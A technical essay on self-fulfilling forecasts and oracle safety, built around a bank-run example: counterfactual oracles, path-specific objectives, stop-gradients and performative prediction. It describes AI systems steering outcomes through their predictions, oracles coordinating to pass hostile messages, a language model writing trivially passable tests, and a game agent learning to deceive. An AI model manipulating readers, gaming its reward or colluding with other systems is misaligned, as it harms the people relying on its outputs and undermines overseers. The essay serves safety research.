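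To prevent coordination, Armstrong proposes an oracle that reasons in two stages. It first works out what everyone else would do if it and every system like it gave some default answer, then picks its own best answer while holding their behaviour fixed. No deal can influence it, because it assumes at the first stage that it has refused. However, this makes its picture of the world slightly false. For example, with two newspapers and a default of 0, the oracle reasons that the other newspaper would print 0.10, and so answers 0.13. If the other newspaper's oracle foresees this, it prints 0.139, and the bank fails with probability 0.142 when the first forecast goes unread.

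The method also requires the oracle to know which oracle it is. A commenter asked what distinguishes "the oracle in this box" from a copy that a distant AI is simulating with identical inputs. Armstrong proposed giving such simulations a prior probability of zero. The commenter replied that adding an instruction to the question can't do this, because the simulated copies would receive it too. The commenter also said that developers who scale up an ordinary training process don't get to choose the prior.

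### The price of each remedy

A shared draw restores the estimate of 0.10 and lets every newspaper publish most of the time, but every influential newspaper has to join. Depositors then lose all the forecasts about a bank at once, whereas separate draws would usually leave them nine out of ten. A blank in every newspaper may also alarm them more than a blank in one. The ten oracles also learn from the same erased banks, so they make the same mistakes. After 212 erasures, an estimate of 0.10 has a standard error of about 0.02, and averaging the forecasts of all ten newspapers does not reduce it. Anyone who wanted to corrupt the oracles would also have to attack only one random device.

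This remedy seems most practical where institutions already work together. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026) gives the example of healthcare providers who build a predictive model jointly from their separate datasets. Such providers could also agree on which patients get no score from any of them.

Without a shared draw, the operators could agree that an erasure at one oracle stops the use of all the others. One forum proposal was that whenever somebody erases an N-day forecast, nobody uses any oracle for N days, and an insurance fund compensates the customers. With ten newspapers, 5,000 banks and an erasure rate of one in a thousand, there would be about 50 erasures a year. Each would stop every newspaper from publishing forecasts for a year, so the public would hardly ever see one. To have an even chance of a year without an erasure, the newspapers would have to erase only about one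 forecast in 72,000. That would give them less than one erased case a year to learn from, and they would need 900 for a standard error of 0.01.

Withholding only forecasts of the same bank loses far fewer forecasts, since only about 1% of banks would go without them each year. This works for numerical forecasts as long as the other newspapers haven't yet gone to print, but an oracle on another subject could still carry a hostile message.

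The simplest way to break a chain of later oracles is to keep their forecast periods from overlapping. Armstrong observed that a single date covered by no oracle's forecast protects every earlier oracle, provided no hostile AI has arisen by then. For annual forecasts, a strict rule against overlap would allow only one oracle in the world at a time. The forum user who had raised the problem noted that such a rule needs worldwide coordination and protects only earlier oracles. The safety of today's oracles depends on people continuing to follow the rule, and they will be tempted by longer forecasts.

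Shorter answers address only the problem of hidden messages. A probability printed to two decimal places has 101 possible values, or less than seven bits, which is far too little for the plans of an AI. But several short answers can add up to a long one. Armstrong and O'Rorke considered asking one oracle for the first five bits of an answer and another for the remaining five. If nobody can check the first half separately, the second oracle can complete a harmful message that the first began. Armstrong and O'Rorke would therefore use such oracles only where people can verify each part before asking for the next.

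Shortening the bank's forecast to a few digits does not bring it back to 0.10 either, since depositors react to the digits they see. It can also make more than one forecast consistent. Suppose ten newspapers with separate draws print only multiples of 0.05. If they all print 0.20, the erased cases fail at a rate of 0.208, which rounds to 0.20. If they all print 0.25, the erased cases fail at a rate of 0.235, which rounds to 0.25.

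Hudson and Treutlein think that only the baseline in which nobody can build an oracle avoids these fixed points. Their claim is too strong for newspapers that can agree on a random draw, because those newspapers need to hide only the forecasts they actually make. It is more persuasive for future oracles, because their operators are not yet around to agree to anything.

Heitzig would remove the predictor's choice instead of searching for a forecast without influence. His oracle reports a set of probabilities determined by a mathematical rule fixed in advance. Under a mild assumption, the set for a simple question is the interval from the probability when the oracle gives no information to the fixed point that repeated questioning would reach. For the bank this is 0.10 to 0.25, which contains every forecast that the counterfactual oracles gave above. His proposal concerns a single oracle. If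 two newspapers used it and depositors reacted to the upper end of each interval, each newspaper would include the other's influence in its own starting point, and both would print 0.175 to 0.25. With ten newspapers, the interval would shrink to 0.235 to 0.25.

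## Path-specific objectives: leaving one causal route out of the score

A designer can also publish every forecast and change what the score counts. The newspaper's forecast affects its score by two routes: the scorer compares it with the outcome, and depositors react to it, which changes the outcome. A *path-specific objective* counts only the effect along the first route.

### Influence diagrams and control incentives

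A *causal influence diagram* is a causal graph with three kinds of node. Decision nodes stand for what an agent chooses, utility nodes for what it tries to maximise, and chance nodes for everything else. In the bank's diagram, the forecast is the decision, and the utility is the forecast's score, minus the squared error. Loan quality, withdrawals and failure are chance nodes. One arrow runs directly from the forecast to the score, and a longer route passes through withdrawals and failure.

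People have long used such diagrams to make better decisions, and *Enhancing LLM Agent Safety via Causal Influence Prompting* (2025) uses them to guide AI agents built on language models, such as one that has to decide whether to run a script. Everitt, Carey and colleagues (2021), in *Agent Incentives*, use them to work out what a training objective encourages. Let U be the agent's utility, and let X_d be the value that a variable X would have if the agent's decision were d. Then U_{X_d} is the utility when the agent's real decision stands but X takes the value X_d. The agent has an *instrumental control incentive* on X if, under every optimal policy, some alternative decision d gives

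𝔼(U_{X_d}) ≠ 𝔼(U),

where both expectations take account of what the agent has observed.

Everitt, Fox and colleagues, in *Incentives from a causal perspective*, explain the definition by imagining two copies of the decision, one of which affects the world only through X. For the bank, the scorer gets one copy of the forecast and depositors get the other. The forecast with the best ordinary score is 0, with an expected penalty of 0.10. If the scorer still gets 0 but depositors read 0.50, the bank fails with probability 0.40 and the expected penalty rises to 0.40. Changing only the depositors' copy changes the score, so the forecaster has a control incentive on withdrawals.

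Everitt and colleagues prove a graphical test for this incentive. A diagram allows a control incentive on X exactly when a directed path runs from the decision through X to a utility node. If there is no such path, no set of numbers can produce the incentive. A path means only that some set of numbers would produce it, and the actual numbers may not. For example, a newspaper whose readers ignore it has the path but no incentive. The test also does not measure how strong an incentive is.

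A variable can affect the score without creating a control incentive. A forecaster that could set loan quality would make all the loans terrible and predict failure, but it has no control incentive on loan quality because no arrow runs from the forecast to the loans. *The Incentives that Shape Behaviour* (Carey, Langlois and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a lecturer who wants good test results and decides whether to put a lecture online. The lecturer has a control incentive on attendance. Student illness affects attendance, but the lecturer has no control incentive on illness because it doesn't depend on the decision.

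### Making part of the world off limits

In *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022) start from the problem that some parts of the world, which they call *delicate*, are hard to write a reward for and easy to manipulate. Bank withdrawals fit this description, since it is hard to say how many people should take their money out of a doubtful bank, and a frightening forecast can easily change the number.

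The paper gives several reasons why a reward may be hard to write. Ranking people's political views may be unethical, and designers may not trust themselves to describe a ranking even where one exists. An agent that can alter the mechanism delivering its reward can also remove any penalty for altering it. Deliberately moving the price of an asset may legally count as market manipulation, which is a concern for anyone who publishes forecasts about banks. Designers may also want to separate roles, as when judges apply the law and ignore the political consequences.

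Instead of writing a better reward, Farquhar and colleagues remove the agent's incentive to control the delicate part. They use Judea Pearl's idea of a *path-specific effect*. One compares an action a with a default action ā, but lets the change from ā to a spread only along selected arrows. Everything reached by the other arrows behaves as if the agent had taken ā. If Z is the delicate variable and Z_ā its value under the default action, the agent's objective is

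𝔼(U_{a, Z_ā}),

the expected utility of taking action a while Z behaves as it would have under ā. The proof that this removes the incentive is short. The objective is equivalent to cutting the arrows that carry the action's influence into Z. No directed path then runs from the decision to Z, so by the graph test there is no control incentive on it.

An agent with this objective gains nothing by changing Z or by keeping it at its default value. In the paper's first worked example, an agent wants to reach an ice cream before it melts. The long way round earns a reward of 1. The short way would earn 10, but a person is standing on it, and the agent can push the person into a river. An ordinary agent pushes the person in. Farquhar and colleagues treat the person's position as delicate and hold it at its current value in the objective. The short way then counts as blocked whatever the agent does,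 so the agent takes the long way.

But if the person is already in the river, the agent takes the short way. When the researchers made the agent act at random a tenth of the time, it sometimes barged by accident and then took advantage of the result. They think this is often what designers want, since the agent adapts to changes it had no incentive to cause.

The framework also covers several earlier proposals, which differ in what they hold fixed and how.

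| Earlier proposal | What the designers hold fixed | Value they use |
|---|---|---|
| Frozen preference model | A user's preferences | The preferences at the start |
| Optimising the current reward function | The reward function | Today's version |
| Counterfactual reward function | The reward function | What it would be under a default policy |
| Decoupled approval | The process that produces the reward | Its response to a different action drawn from the same policy |
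| Context swapping | The users that a system serves | Users whom other systems have been serving |
| Ignoring effects through a channel | Any chosen channel | Its behaviour after some natural decision |

Farquhar and colleagues note that context swapping only weakens the control incentive, because each system eventually gets the same users back. *Incentives from a causal perspective* also lists counterfactual oracles among the methods that remove the incentive. An oracle's designers treat the absence of a forecast as the default, and they sometimes bring it about by erasing the forecast.

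### The bank's forecast depends on the default

Suppose the designers treat withdrawals as delicate and hold them at the level that a default forecast d would cause. In the objective, the bank then fails with probability h(d) whatever the newspaper prints, so squared error again rewards honest forecasts, and the best forecast is h(d). For the weaker bank, whose best-scoring forecast was certain failure, the best forecast becomes 0.30 if the default is to publish nothing.

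The formula is the same as for Hudson and Treutlein's oracle, which predicts what would happen if people read a simpler oracle's number.

| Default | Best forecast | Chance of failure after publication |
|---|---|---|
| Silence | 0.10 | 0.16 |
| A forecast of 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| A forecast of 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.34 |
| A forecast of 1 | 0.70 | 0.52 |

The fixed point is the only default that the method returns as its forecast. The method removes the reward for changing depositors' behaviour, then forecasts what happens when they behave in the chosen way. If that way is their reaction to a forecast of 0.25, the method also forecasts 0.25, the forecast that fully includes its own influence. So the theorem about incentives holds for every default, but only some defaults give a forecast that anyone would describe as free of influence.

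Farquhar and colleagues suggest three ways to set the default. The most principled is a policy baseline, in which the designers pick a trustworthy policy and simulate how the delicate variable would change under it. If they can't do that, they can write a rule for how the variable tends to change by itself, or hold it at its present value.

Each of these can go wrong when the forecast is about a bank. In the paper's recommender system experiment, the policy baseline recommends articles at random, which may be a reasonable substitute for having no recommender. But a newspaper that printed random probabilities between 0 and 1 would print 0.50 on average, and the bank would fail with probability 0.40, so a random forecast is a poor substitute for no forecast.

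Holding depositors at their present mood has a different drawback, because the newspaper may have caused that mood. Suppose it publishes a new forecast every week, each time resetting the default to the depositors' reaction to the last one. If it starts from silence, its forecasts rise to the fixed point, 0.25, as they did when depositors remembered last year's forecast. A stop-gradient, which treats a value as a constant while training adjusts the model, amounts to resetting the default at every training step. Farquhar and colleagues require a default that doesn't depend on the agent's current policy, because the usual guarantees that training converges depend on this condition. In the bank example, training converges even without it, but to the fixed point.

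### What the designers have to know

The method needs a correct causal graph. Suppose only two thirds of the newspaper's effect runs through depositors, and the rest runs through other banks, which read the forecast and stop lending to this one. A designer who has never heard of interbank lending cuts the depositors' route and sets the default to silence. In the objective, the bank now fails with probability 0.10 + 0.2p, so the expected penalty is

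0.10 + 0.6p².

The best forecast is 0, the same as if the designer had cut nothing. Cutting two thirds of the influence didn't move the forecast any closer to 0.10, because a forecaster will use any remaining route as far as that improves its score. If the remaining route carried only a sixth of the effect, the best forecast would be about 0.06.

The designers also need a model of how depositors would behave under the default, and published records may not be enough to build one. Suppose the newspaper has printed 0.25 for banks like this every year, and a quarter of them have failed. These records fit the original bank, but they fit two others equally well. One fails with probability 0.20 without a forecast and 0.20 + 0.2p with a forecast of p, and the other fails with probability 0.25 whatever the newspaper prints. If the default is to print nothing, the best forecasts for the three banks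 are 0.10, 0.20 and 0.25. Records of different forecasts would help only if the forecasts varied for reasons unrelated to the loans. Erasing a few forecasts would settle the question, but a newspaper willing to do that might not need the model.

The model also has to be specific to the circumstances. In a crisis, people withdraw money whether or not there is a forecast. Suppose these withdrawals raise the chance of failure in a crisis from 0.15 to 0.30, and the chance in a calm year is 0.05. If the designers hold withdrawals at what they would have been this year without a forecast, the best forecasts are 0.30 and 0.05. If they use the average level of withdrawals in every year, and crises come one year in five, the best forecasts are 0.18 and 0.08. Both pairs average 0.10 over the long run, so checking that average would not reveal the error.

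Some path-specific effects can't be measured even with perfect experiments. Suppose the forecast lowers the bank's share price, which frightens depositors and makes it harder for the bank to raise capital. The designers want to count the effect on capital but not the effect on depositors. To measure this, the share price would have to be at its actual level when the bank approaches investors and at its no-forecast level when depositors look it up, which no experiment can arrange for a single bank. Farquhar and colleagues cite a 2005 theorem by Avin, Shpitser and Pearl that identifies these cases, and say it rules out experimental measurement in their setting of anything beyond single-step effects.

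A simulator can show the two groups different prices, so designers can still compute the objective in simulation, given further assumptions about how the actual and default situations relate. The simplest fix for the newspaper is probably to treat the share price as delicate too. This returns the forecast to 0.10 but ignores an effect that the designers wanted to count.

### An unwanted influence without an incentive

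A system with no incentive to influence something may still influence it. Everitt and colleagues deliberately leave side effects out of their definition, so Farquhar and colleagues add a third condition. The delicate variable must be *stable*, meaning that actions not aimed at it are unlikely to do harm. They compare such a variable to a puzzle box, which opens easily when pressed in the right places but stays shut if someone fumbles with it or uses it as a mallet.

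A bank with nervous depositors isn't stable. The forecaster with a silent default has no incentive to cause a run, but when the newspaper prints its forecast of 0.10, the chance of failure rises to 0.16. The score-seeking forecaster would have forecast 0 and left the chance at 0.10, so removing the incentive leads to six more failures in every hundred. For the weaker bank, removing it prevents 42 failures in every hundred, since the chance of failure is 0.48 after a forecast of 0.30 and 0.90 after a forecast of certain failure. Whether the incentive does harm depends on whether it pushes the forecast up or down.

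Farquhar and colleagues found the same limit in their second experiment, which used a recommender system simulation that Krueger, Maharaj and Leike built in 2020, with ten types of user and ten types of article. Each system earned a reward when a user clicked, users who clicked came back more often, and all users grew more interested in whatever the systems showed them. Every ten steps, the training procedure copied the best systems over the worst, which favoured systems that had made their users more predictable. The researchers treated users' preferences as delicate but not their loyalty, because they thought a service may fairly earn loyalty by being good. They then changed the score for copying to measure how well each system would have done if preferences had followed the default.

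Over 100 runs, all three kinds of default reduced the drift in preferences, with no meaningful loss of accuracy and less than 15% more training time. Loyalty changed about as much as before. Even a system that recommended articles at random caused some drift in preferences, and an accurate system causes more because it shows people the same topics repeatedly. The simulation assumes that exposure changes preferences, so it can't show how stable real preferences are. Farquhar and colleagues suggest that political views may be fairly stable, since they already withstand pressure from many directions. But they think stability can hardly ever be proved, though an example can disprove it.

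The influence may even be systematic. Farquhar and colleagues imagine a user for whom the most interesting article, given their existing beliefs, would also radicalise them. A recommender with no incentive to change the user's beliefs will still pick that article every time, because it is the most interesting.

### Penalising the influence

Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, make a similar criticism of methods that keep a recommender from reasoning about manipulation, citing Farquhar and colleagues' method as an example. They propose predicting, before deployment, how a recommender would change its users' preferences, and penalising changes that stray too far from ones the designers trust. Their two trusted baselines were the preferences users started with and the preferences users would develop if they saw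 random recommendations.

Carroll and colleagues trained a model on 7,500 simulated histories of users choosing items, checked its predictions on another 2,500, and tested the idea on simulated users with known preferences. A recommender trained to maximise long-term engagement scored 7.49 on engagement, compared with 5.71 for one that looked only at the next click, because it pushed users towards preferences that were easier to satisfy. The same recommendations scored −0.08 against users' initial preferences and −1.09 against the random baseline. When both measures were added to the training objective, engagement fell to 5.28, but the other two scores rose to 6.21 and 4.57. Most of the benefit remained when they trained on their learned model of users instead of the true one. The users were idealised, and the setting was designed so that manipulation would be rewarded. Carroll and colleagues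 say they can't guarantee that the results would carry over to real people.

The penalised recommender still has a control incentive on preferences, because it now gains by keeping them near the baselines. Carroll and colleagues acknowledge that a system that works to keep people's preferences as they are is also undesirable, and they combine several measures partly as a hedge.

For a forecaster, the mixture gives strange answers. Suppose the newspaper's penalty is the sum of its squared error when depositors react to the published forecast and its squared error when they react as they would to silence. For the original bank, the expected total is

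0.20 + 0.20p + 0.80p²,

so the best forecast is still 0. For the weaker bank it is 0.375, which matches neither the 0.30 chance of failure without a forecast nor the 0.525 chance that follows publication. A recommender can sensibly trade some engagement for less influence on its users, but the same trade makes a forecast false. If the newspaper wants to do less harm, it would be better to compute 0.10 honestly and then decide separately whether to print it.

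### When every route runs through the reader

Sahbane, Ward and Åslund (2023), in *Experiments with Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception*, tested a path-specific objective in two small games. In the first, a player is strong nine times out of ten and chooses whether to defend or retreat. An opponent sees the choice and decides whether to attack. Without any safeguard, the player learned to defend even when weak, which deceives the opponent. When the score left out the route through the opponent's decision, the player learned to defend only when strong.

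In the second game, the player knows a number that the other player is trying to guess, and can earn points only by affecting the guess. With that route removed from the score, nothing the player did changed its expected score, so it learned nothing. The researchers' alternative, shielding, checks each candidate policy for deception and keeps the best one that passes. Shielding worked in both games, but the games are tiny, and the method must start from a policy known to be safe.

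A forecaster scored on accuracy avoids the problem in the second game, because its forecast affects the score directly as well as through readers. The weather service would have the problem if its designers rewarded it for reducing the number of boats that need rescue. A bulletin can prevent rescues only by changing what skippers do, so if the designers treated the skippers' decisions as delicate, every bulletin would earn the same reward. Path-specific objectives are therefore useful for training a predictor to be accurate, but not for training it directly to be helpful.

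### Recent uses, and checking that the incentive is gone

*MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) applies the same graph test to a different kind of training for AI agents. The method trains an agent one step at a time and replaces the rewards it would earn later with an overseer's judgement of how useful each step will be. The paper proves that when the agent takes a step, it has no control incentive on later states or rewards, whereas an ordinary reinforcement-learning agent has one on all of them. In one experiment, a language model wrote tests for a program and then wrote the program. It learned to write tests that were trivial to pass under ordinary training but not under MONA.

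The method removes the reward for schemes that need several steps, but the theorem does not rule out that a model acquired a preference for such schemes elsewhere, or that it can gain by misleading the overseer within a single step. The overseer's judgement must also not depend on what actually happened. When the researchers let it depend on outcomes, the schemes could return.

The same loophole can make the graph test fail. *Incentives from a causal perspective* describes a common arrangement in which one part of a system, the actor, chooses actions and another part, the critic, scores them. The actor's reward is the critic's score, so the diagram for a single decision has no path from the action through the state of the world to the reward. But the critic learns to predict real rewards, which depend on the state, so the actor ends up behaving as if it wanted to control the state. The same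 problem could arise at a newspaper if an editor graded forecasts before the end of the year. The grade would come before any bank run, but an editor who learns from past outcomes which forecasts turn out well will start to favour the ones that make banks predictable.

*Incentive-Responsive Agents* (2026) calls the whole analysis descriptive because it derives an agent's incentives from a causal graph that somebody has to supply. The paper itself studies incentives that designers install in long-lived personal AI agents, and measures whether they change the agents' behavior. By its standard, an incentive that plays no part in an agent's decisions produces no response, however people describe it.

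The newspaper's engineers could apply that standard by training a forecaster for the weaker bank in a simulator, then halving the strength of depositors' reactions and training it again. A score-seeking forecaster would change its forecast from 1 to 0.375. One trained with a silent default should forecast 0.30 both times. If its forecast changes, some route from the forecast to the score is still open.

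## What a stop-gradient removes and what it leaves

Unlike a path-specific objective, a stop-gradient doesn't need a model of how depositors would behave under the default. It is an instruction that passes a value forward in training but makes the program treat that value as a constant when computing gradients, the slopes that determine which way training moves the forecast. Machine-learning libraries such as PyTorch include it as a standard command. Oesterheld and colleagues point out that no mathematical function does this, because a function that returns its input unchanged cannot have a slope of zero everywhere. Their symbol for it is therefore a convention borrowed from programming.

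### Two parts of one gradient

Suppose the newspaper trains its forecaster by gradient descent, moving the forecast a little at a time in the direction that lowers the expected penalty. Izzo, Ying and Zou (2021), in *How to Learn when Data Reacts to Your Model*, split the slope of the penalty in two by varying the model and the data separately. If the bank fails with probability q, the expected squared error is q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p². Changing p while q stays fixed gives a slope of 2(p − q). Changing q while p stays fixed gives 1 − 2p, multiplied by h′(p), the rate at which the forecast moves the chance of failure. The full slope is

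2(p − h(p)) + (1 − 2p)h′(p).

The *matching part*, 2(p − h(p)), is zero when the forecast equals the chance of failure that follows it. The *steering part*, (1 − 2p)h′(p), comes from the forecast's effect on the chance of failure. For the bank, these are 0.8p − 0.20 and 0.6 − 1.2p. At the fixed point, 0.25, the matching part is 0 and the steering part is 0.30, so training on the full slope lowers the forecast from there to 0.

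For the weaker bank, the fixed point is 0.75, where the steering part is −0.30 and pushes the forecast up to 1. The steering part changes sign at 0.50 because a forecast below 0.50 scores better if the bank survives, and a forecast above 0.50 scores better if it fails.

A stop-gradient on h(p) removes the steering part of the gradient. Ordinary training often removes it too, without an explicit stop-gradient. If the bank has already failed or survived when the newspaper updates its model, the outcome Y is a recorded 1 or 0, so the slope of the penalty (p − Y)² is 2(p − Y). Averaged over many banks, this slope is 2(p − h(p)), which is the matching part alone.

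The part that a stop-gradient removes can make a large difference. Oesterheld and colleagues generated 1,000 random response functions for events with five possible outcomes, and 948 of the runs finished. The best-scoring forecast was on average 0.152 away from the fixed point, out of a maximum possible distance of about 1.41 between two forecasts.

### Why the forecast still ends at 0.25

The forecaster starts at 0.10, the no-influence forecast. If the newspaper publishes each forecast and then refits the model completely to the outcomes, the forecast repeats the earlier corrections to 0.16, 0.196 and so on. Each refit closes 40% of the remaining gap to the fixed point, so the forecast is within 0.01 of it after six refits. Gradient descent with a learning rate of 0.05 moves toward the same point more slowly and takes 67 updates to get as close.

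The stop-gradient removes the training signal for steering depositors, but the forecaster still settles on the self-consistent forecast because the depositors' reaction remains in the training data.

In path-specific terms, the stop-gradient uses the forecaster's current forecast as the default, so the default moves with every update. Training can stop only where the default equals the best forecast. If the designers instead fixed the default at silence, the matching part would be 2(p − 0.10), and training would stay at 0.10.

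Once the newspaper publishes, the original bank fails more often under the stop-gradient than after either the no-influence forecast or the score-seeking forecast of 0. The weaker bank fails in 75% of cases under the stop-gradient, which is better than after a forecast of certain failure but much worse than after the no-influence forecast.

### A game between the forecast and the world model

Oesterheld and colleagues, building on a forum post by Treutlein and Hudson, show that this result does not depend on the bank's numbers. A forecast is *performatively stable* if no other forecast would score better on the outcomes that the original forecast brings about. If publishing p makes the bank fail with probability h(p), then under a strictly proper scoring rule the only report with the best expected score is h(p). A published forecast p is therefore stable exactly when p = h(p), meaning that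 p is a fixed point of h.

They also describe the same condition as a game with two players. The first player chooses p and scores best when p matches q. The second chooses q and scores best when q matches h(p). In the bank's Nash equilibrium, p = q and q = 0.10 + 0.6p, so both equal 0.25. The players must move at the same time, because if the first player moves before the second, its choice also determines q, and the best p is 0 again.

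The post suggests that the two players could be parts of one oracle, with one part making the forecast and the other updating the model of the world. This matters for a predictor trained only on historical data, where its forecasts could not influence the outcomes. Such a predictor may learn to make its forecast match its beliefs, and those beliefs may correctly include the effect of the forecast it is about to publish. If so, it could reach 0.25 by reasoning, with no training after publication. A trained system might not reason this way, but if it did, it could settle only at a fixed point.

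Treutlein and Hudson prefer such an oracle to a score-seeking one because it reports what it believes and does not choose among several fixed points to suit a goal. They still think the safest oracles would predict only things they cannot influence, because the search for a fixed point can itself lead to a bad outcome.

### When the updates converge

The game identifies the fixed points where training could settle, but training may not reach one. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that training converges to a fixed point if it starts close enough and takes small enough steps, provided the forecast's influence at that point is weaker than γ/β. γ and β are lower and upper limits on how sharply the scoring rule curves there. For an event with two outcomes, the scoring rule has only one direction to curve in, so the ratio can be 1, and a response function with a slope between −1 and 1 at the fixed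 point is enough. The bank's slope of 0.6 meets this condition.

With more than two outcomes, the ratio depends on the score. Squared error curves equally in every direction, so its ratio is still 1. The logarithmic score, which developers use to train language models, curves unequally when some outcomes are rare. Suppose that at the fixed point a bank survives with probability 0.90, a rival takes it over with probability 0.09, and it fails with probability 0.01. The ratio is then about 0.09, so the theorem guarantees convergence only if the forecast has very little influence. Training might still converge with stronger influence, because the condition is sufficient but not necessary.

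The slope also determines which fixed points training can find. In the curved bank example, the slopes at the fixed points 0.10, 0.60 and 0.90 are 0.40, 1.225 and 0.64. Small steps move the forecast away from 0.60 because the slope there is greater than 1. A forecaster that starts at 0.59 therefore ends at 0.10, and one that starts at 0.61 ends at 0.90. Nobody steered the bank towards failure in the second case, but the harm to depositors is the same as if someone had. The designers can choose the starting value, and should choose a low one.

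A forecast may settle under small updates even when complete refitting makes it oscillate. Suppose a regulator responds to alarming forecasts, so that the chance of failure is 0.80 after any forecast up to 0.40, falls steadily to 0.20 as the forecast rises to 0.60, and stays at 0.20 for higher forecasts. The fixed point is 0.50, where the slope is −3. A newspaper that refits completely every year ends up alternating between 0.20 and 0.80. With a learning rate of 0.05, each update removes 40% of the gap near the fixed point, and the forecast settles at 0.50.

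Complete refitting can also fail to converge because of the loss's shape, even when the model's influence on the data is weak. *Performative Prediction* shows that convergence is guaranteed only if the loss is *strongly convex*, meaning that it curves upwards by at least a fixed amount everywhere. Izzo and colleagues give an example without this curvature, in which a model has one parameter θ between −1 and 1, its loss is θ times a data value z, and z averages, say, 0.5 + θ. Complete refitting jumps between 1 and −1 forever. Gradient steps that ignore θ's effect on z settle at −0.5, while the lowest loss after deployment is at −0.25.

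Real outcomes are also noisy, because each bank either fails or doesn't. Farina and Perdomo report that, under suitable conditions on the loss and the influence, complete refitting on the full distribution closes the gap exponentially fast. For learning from samples, they report a guaranteed bound on the squared distance that shrinks only in proportion to 1/T after T steps.

### Learners that put the steering part back

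Izzo and colleagues consider the missing steering part a defect because they think training should minimize loss on the data that the deployed model produces, and a stable model can be far from that minimum. Their method, PerfGD, takes a few steps with the matching part alone, then estimates the steering part by comparing how the model changed with how the data changed. For the bank, forecasts of 0.10 and 0.16 lead to failure rates of 0.16 and 0.196, so the slope is 0.036/0.06 = 0.6. The method can then add 0.6(1 − 2p) to every later update and take the forecast to 0. It needs no information about depositors beyond the records that a forecaster with a stop-gradient already collects.

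*Adaptive Gradient-Based Methods for a Broader Class of Optimization Problems* (2026) also estimates the two parts separately. *Achieve Performatively Optimal Policy for Performative Reinforcement Learning* (2025) studies agents whose policies change their environment, and notes that a policy can be stable without being the best, or the best without being stable. *Local and Global Stability in Performative Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the optimum as a stronger, more specialised target that needs extra conditions to reach.

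*When Predictions Shape Reality* warns that a stable model may even have the highest possible loss, and a small change to the bank produces such a case. If the bank fails with probability 0.20 + 0.6p, the fixed point is 0.50 and the expected squared error is

0.20 + 0.20p − 0.20p²,

which is largest at p = 0.50, where it is 0.25. Forecasts of 0 and 1 would both score better, at 0.20. However, 0.50 is the only one of the three that is true after publication. Whether the missing part is a defect depends on whether the designers want low loss or a correct forecast. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* gives two practical reasons for preferring stability, which are that it is easier to certify and that the main algorithms require only retraining.

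A designer can also restore the steering part unintentionally by switching to a trial-and-error learner. A *policy-gradient* learner draws its forecasts at random from a distribution, receives a penalty for each, and shifts the distribution towards forecasts with lower penalties. For the bank, a forecast of 0.25 has an expected penalty of 0.1875 and a forecast of 0.20 has one of 0.172, so the learner drifts downwards. It uses only the size of each penalty, not how the penalty is calculated from the forecast and the outcome, and lower forecasts receive lower penalties partly because they make the bank safer. A learner that keeps a table of the average penalty for every forecast and picks the forecast with the lowest average, as in *Q-learning*, ends up forecasting 0 for the same reason.

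A learner trained with policy gradients can get the effect of a stop-gradient by drawing two forecasts independently, publishing one and scoring the other against the outcome. The scored forecast has no effect on that outcome. Oesterheld and colleagues connect this method with decoupled approval and suggest it for scores that have no usable gradient. The forecast still ends at 0.25, because the published forecast comes from the same learner.

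| How the forecaster learns | Original bank | Weaker bank |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient with a stop-gradient | 0.25 | 0.75 |
| Full gradient, both parts | 0 | 1 |
| Policy gradient or table of average penalties | 0 | 1 |
| Policy gradient, separate draws for publishing and scoring | 0.25 | 0.75 |
| Any of these, trained only on erased forecasts | 0.10 | 0.30 |

As the last row shows, erasure has the advantage that its effect doesn't depend on the learning rule, because an erased case has no steering part to remove.

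The same ambiguity affects *regret*, a learner's shortfall against a better forecaster. Oesterheld and colleagues measure it on the outcomes that actually occurred, and prove, under some technical conditions, that average regret goes to zero exactly when average prediction error does. By this measure, a newspaper that always prints 0.25 has no regret. Other researchers score the rival on the outcomes its own forecasts would have caused. The newspaper's regret against a rival that always prints 0 is then 0.0875 per forecast, so a learner that minimised this kind of regret would learn to steer outcomes with its forecasts.

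### An outer loop that selects for steering

A stop-gradient controls only the updates it is part of, not the outer loop in which developers usually compare several trained models and keep the best. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) studies what happens when a learner can improve its score by changing its own future data. The paper calls an incentive *present* if the behaviour it encourages would raise the score, *hidden* if the learning algorithm would not find that behaviour even with unlimited capacity and training, and *revealed* if it would.

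Two tests were deliberately simple, on the reasoning that a learner in such a small world would certainly pursue any incentive revealed to it. In the first, the learner predicts two random numbers that both average zero, so the most accurate prediction for each is 0. But if its prediction for one of them exceeds 0.5, the other number has no randomness at the next step. Predicting 0.5 instead of 0 adds 0.25 to the expected squared error now and removes the whole variance of the other number from the error one step later. Learners trained with ordinary gradient descent almost never learned to do this.

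The researchers then added *population-based training*, which trains many learners side by side. At regular intervals it replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth and randomly adjusts settings such as the learning rate. The measure of performance was still the prediction loss. With large populations and short intervals, the learners often gave the dishonest prediction. Population-based training ranks learners by their loss at the end of an interval, and by then a learner that sacrificed accuracy earlier has made its own task easier.

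The second test is a prisoner's dilemma in which an agent plays against its own previous move. Whatever that move was, defecting now earns half a point more than cooperating, but constant cooperation earns 0 per round and constant defection earns −0.5. The agent optimised only the immediate reward, so it should have defected, and without the outer loop it did. Population-based training again often produced cooperation, even when the copying happened after every step and the outer loop's time horizon was no longer than the learner's.

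Krueger and colleagues attribute that last result to correlation. An agent that is cooperating now was probably cooperating a moment ago, so cooperators tend to have higher rewards and are more likely to be copied. To test this explanation, they ran Q-learning with no outer loop, no weight on future rewards, and random actions a tenth of the time. The learner ended up mostly cooperating in 10 of 30 runs. Its estimates came mainly from rounds in which its previous move matched its current one, so they measured the reward that accompanied an action rather than the effect of choosing it. This happened only when the researchers gave the learner a favourable start; otherwise it always learned to defect.

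Their remedy, *context swapping*, rotates the learners through separate copies of the environment, so each learner leaves before its investment pays off and the next one gets the benefit. In both tests, this reduced the unwanted behaviour to near the level seen without an outer loop, and Q-learning no longer became mostly cooperative in any run. The exception was small populations with very frequent copying, where cooperation was as high as 20%.

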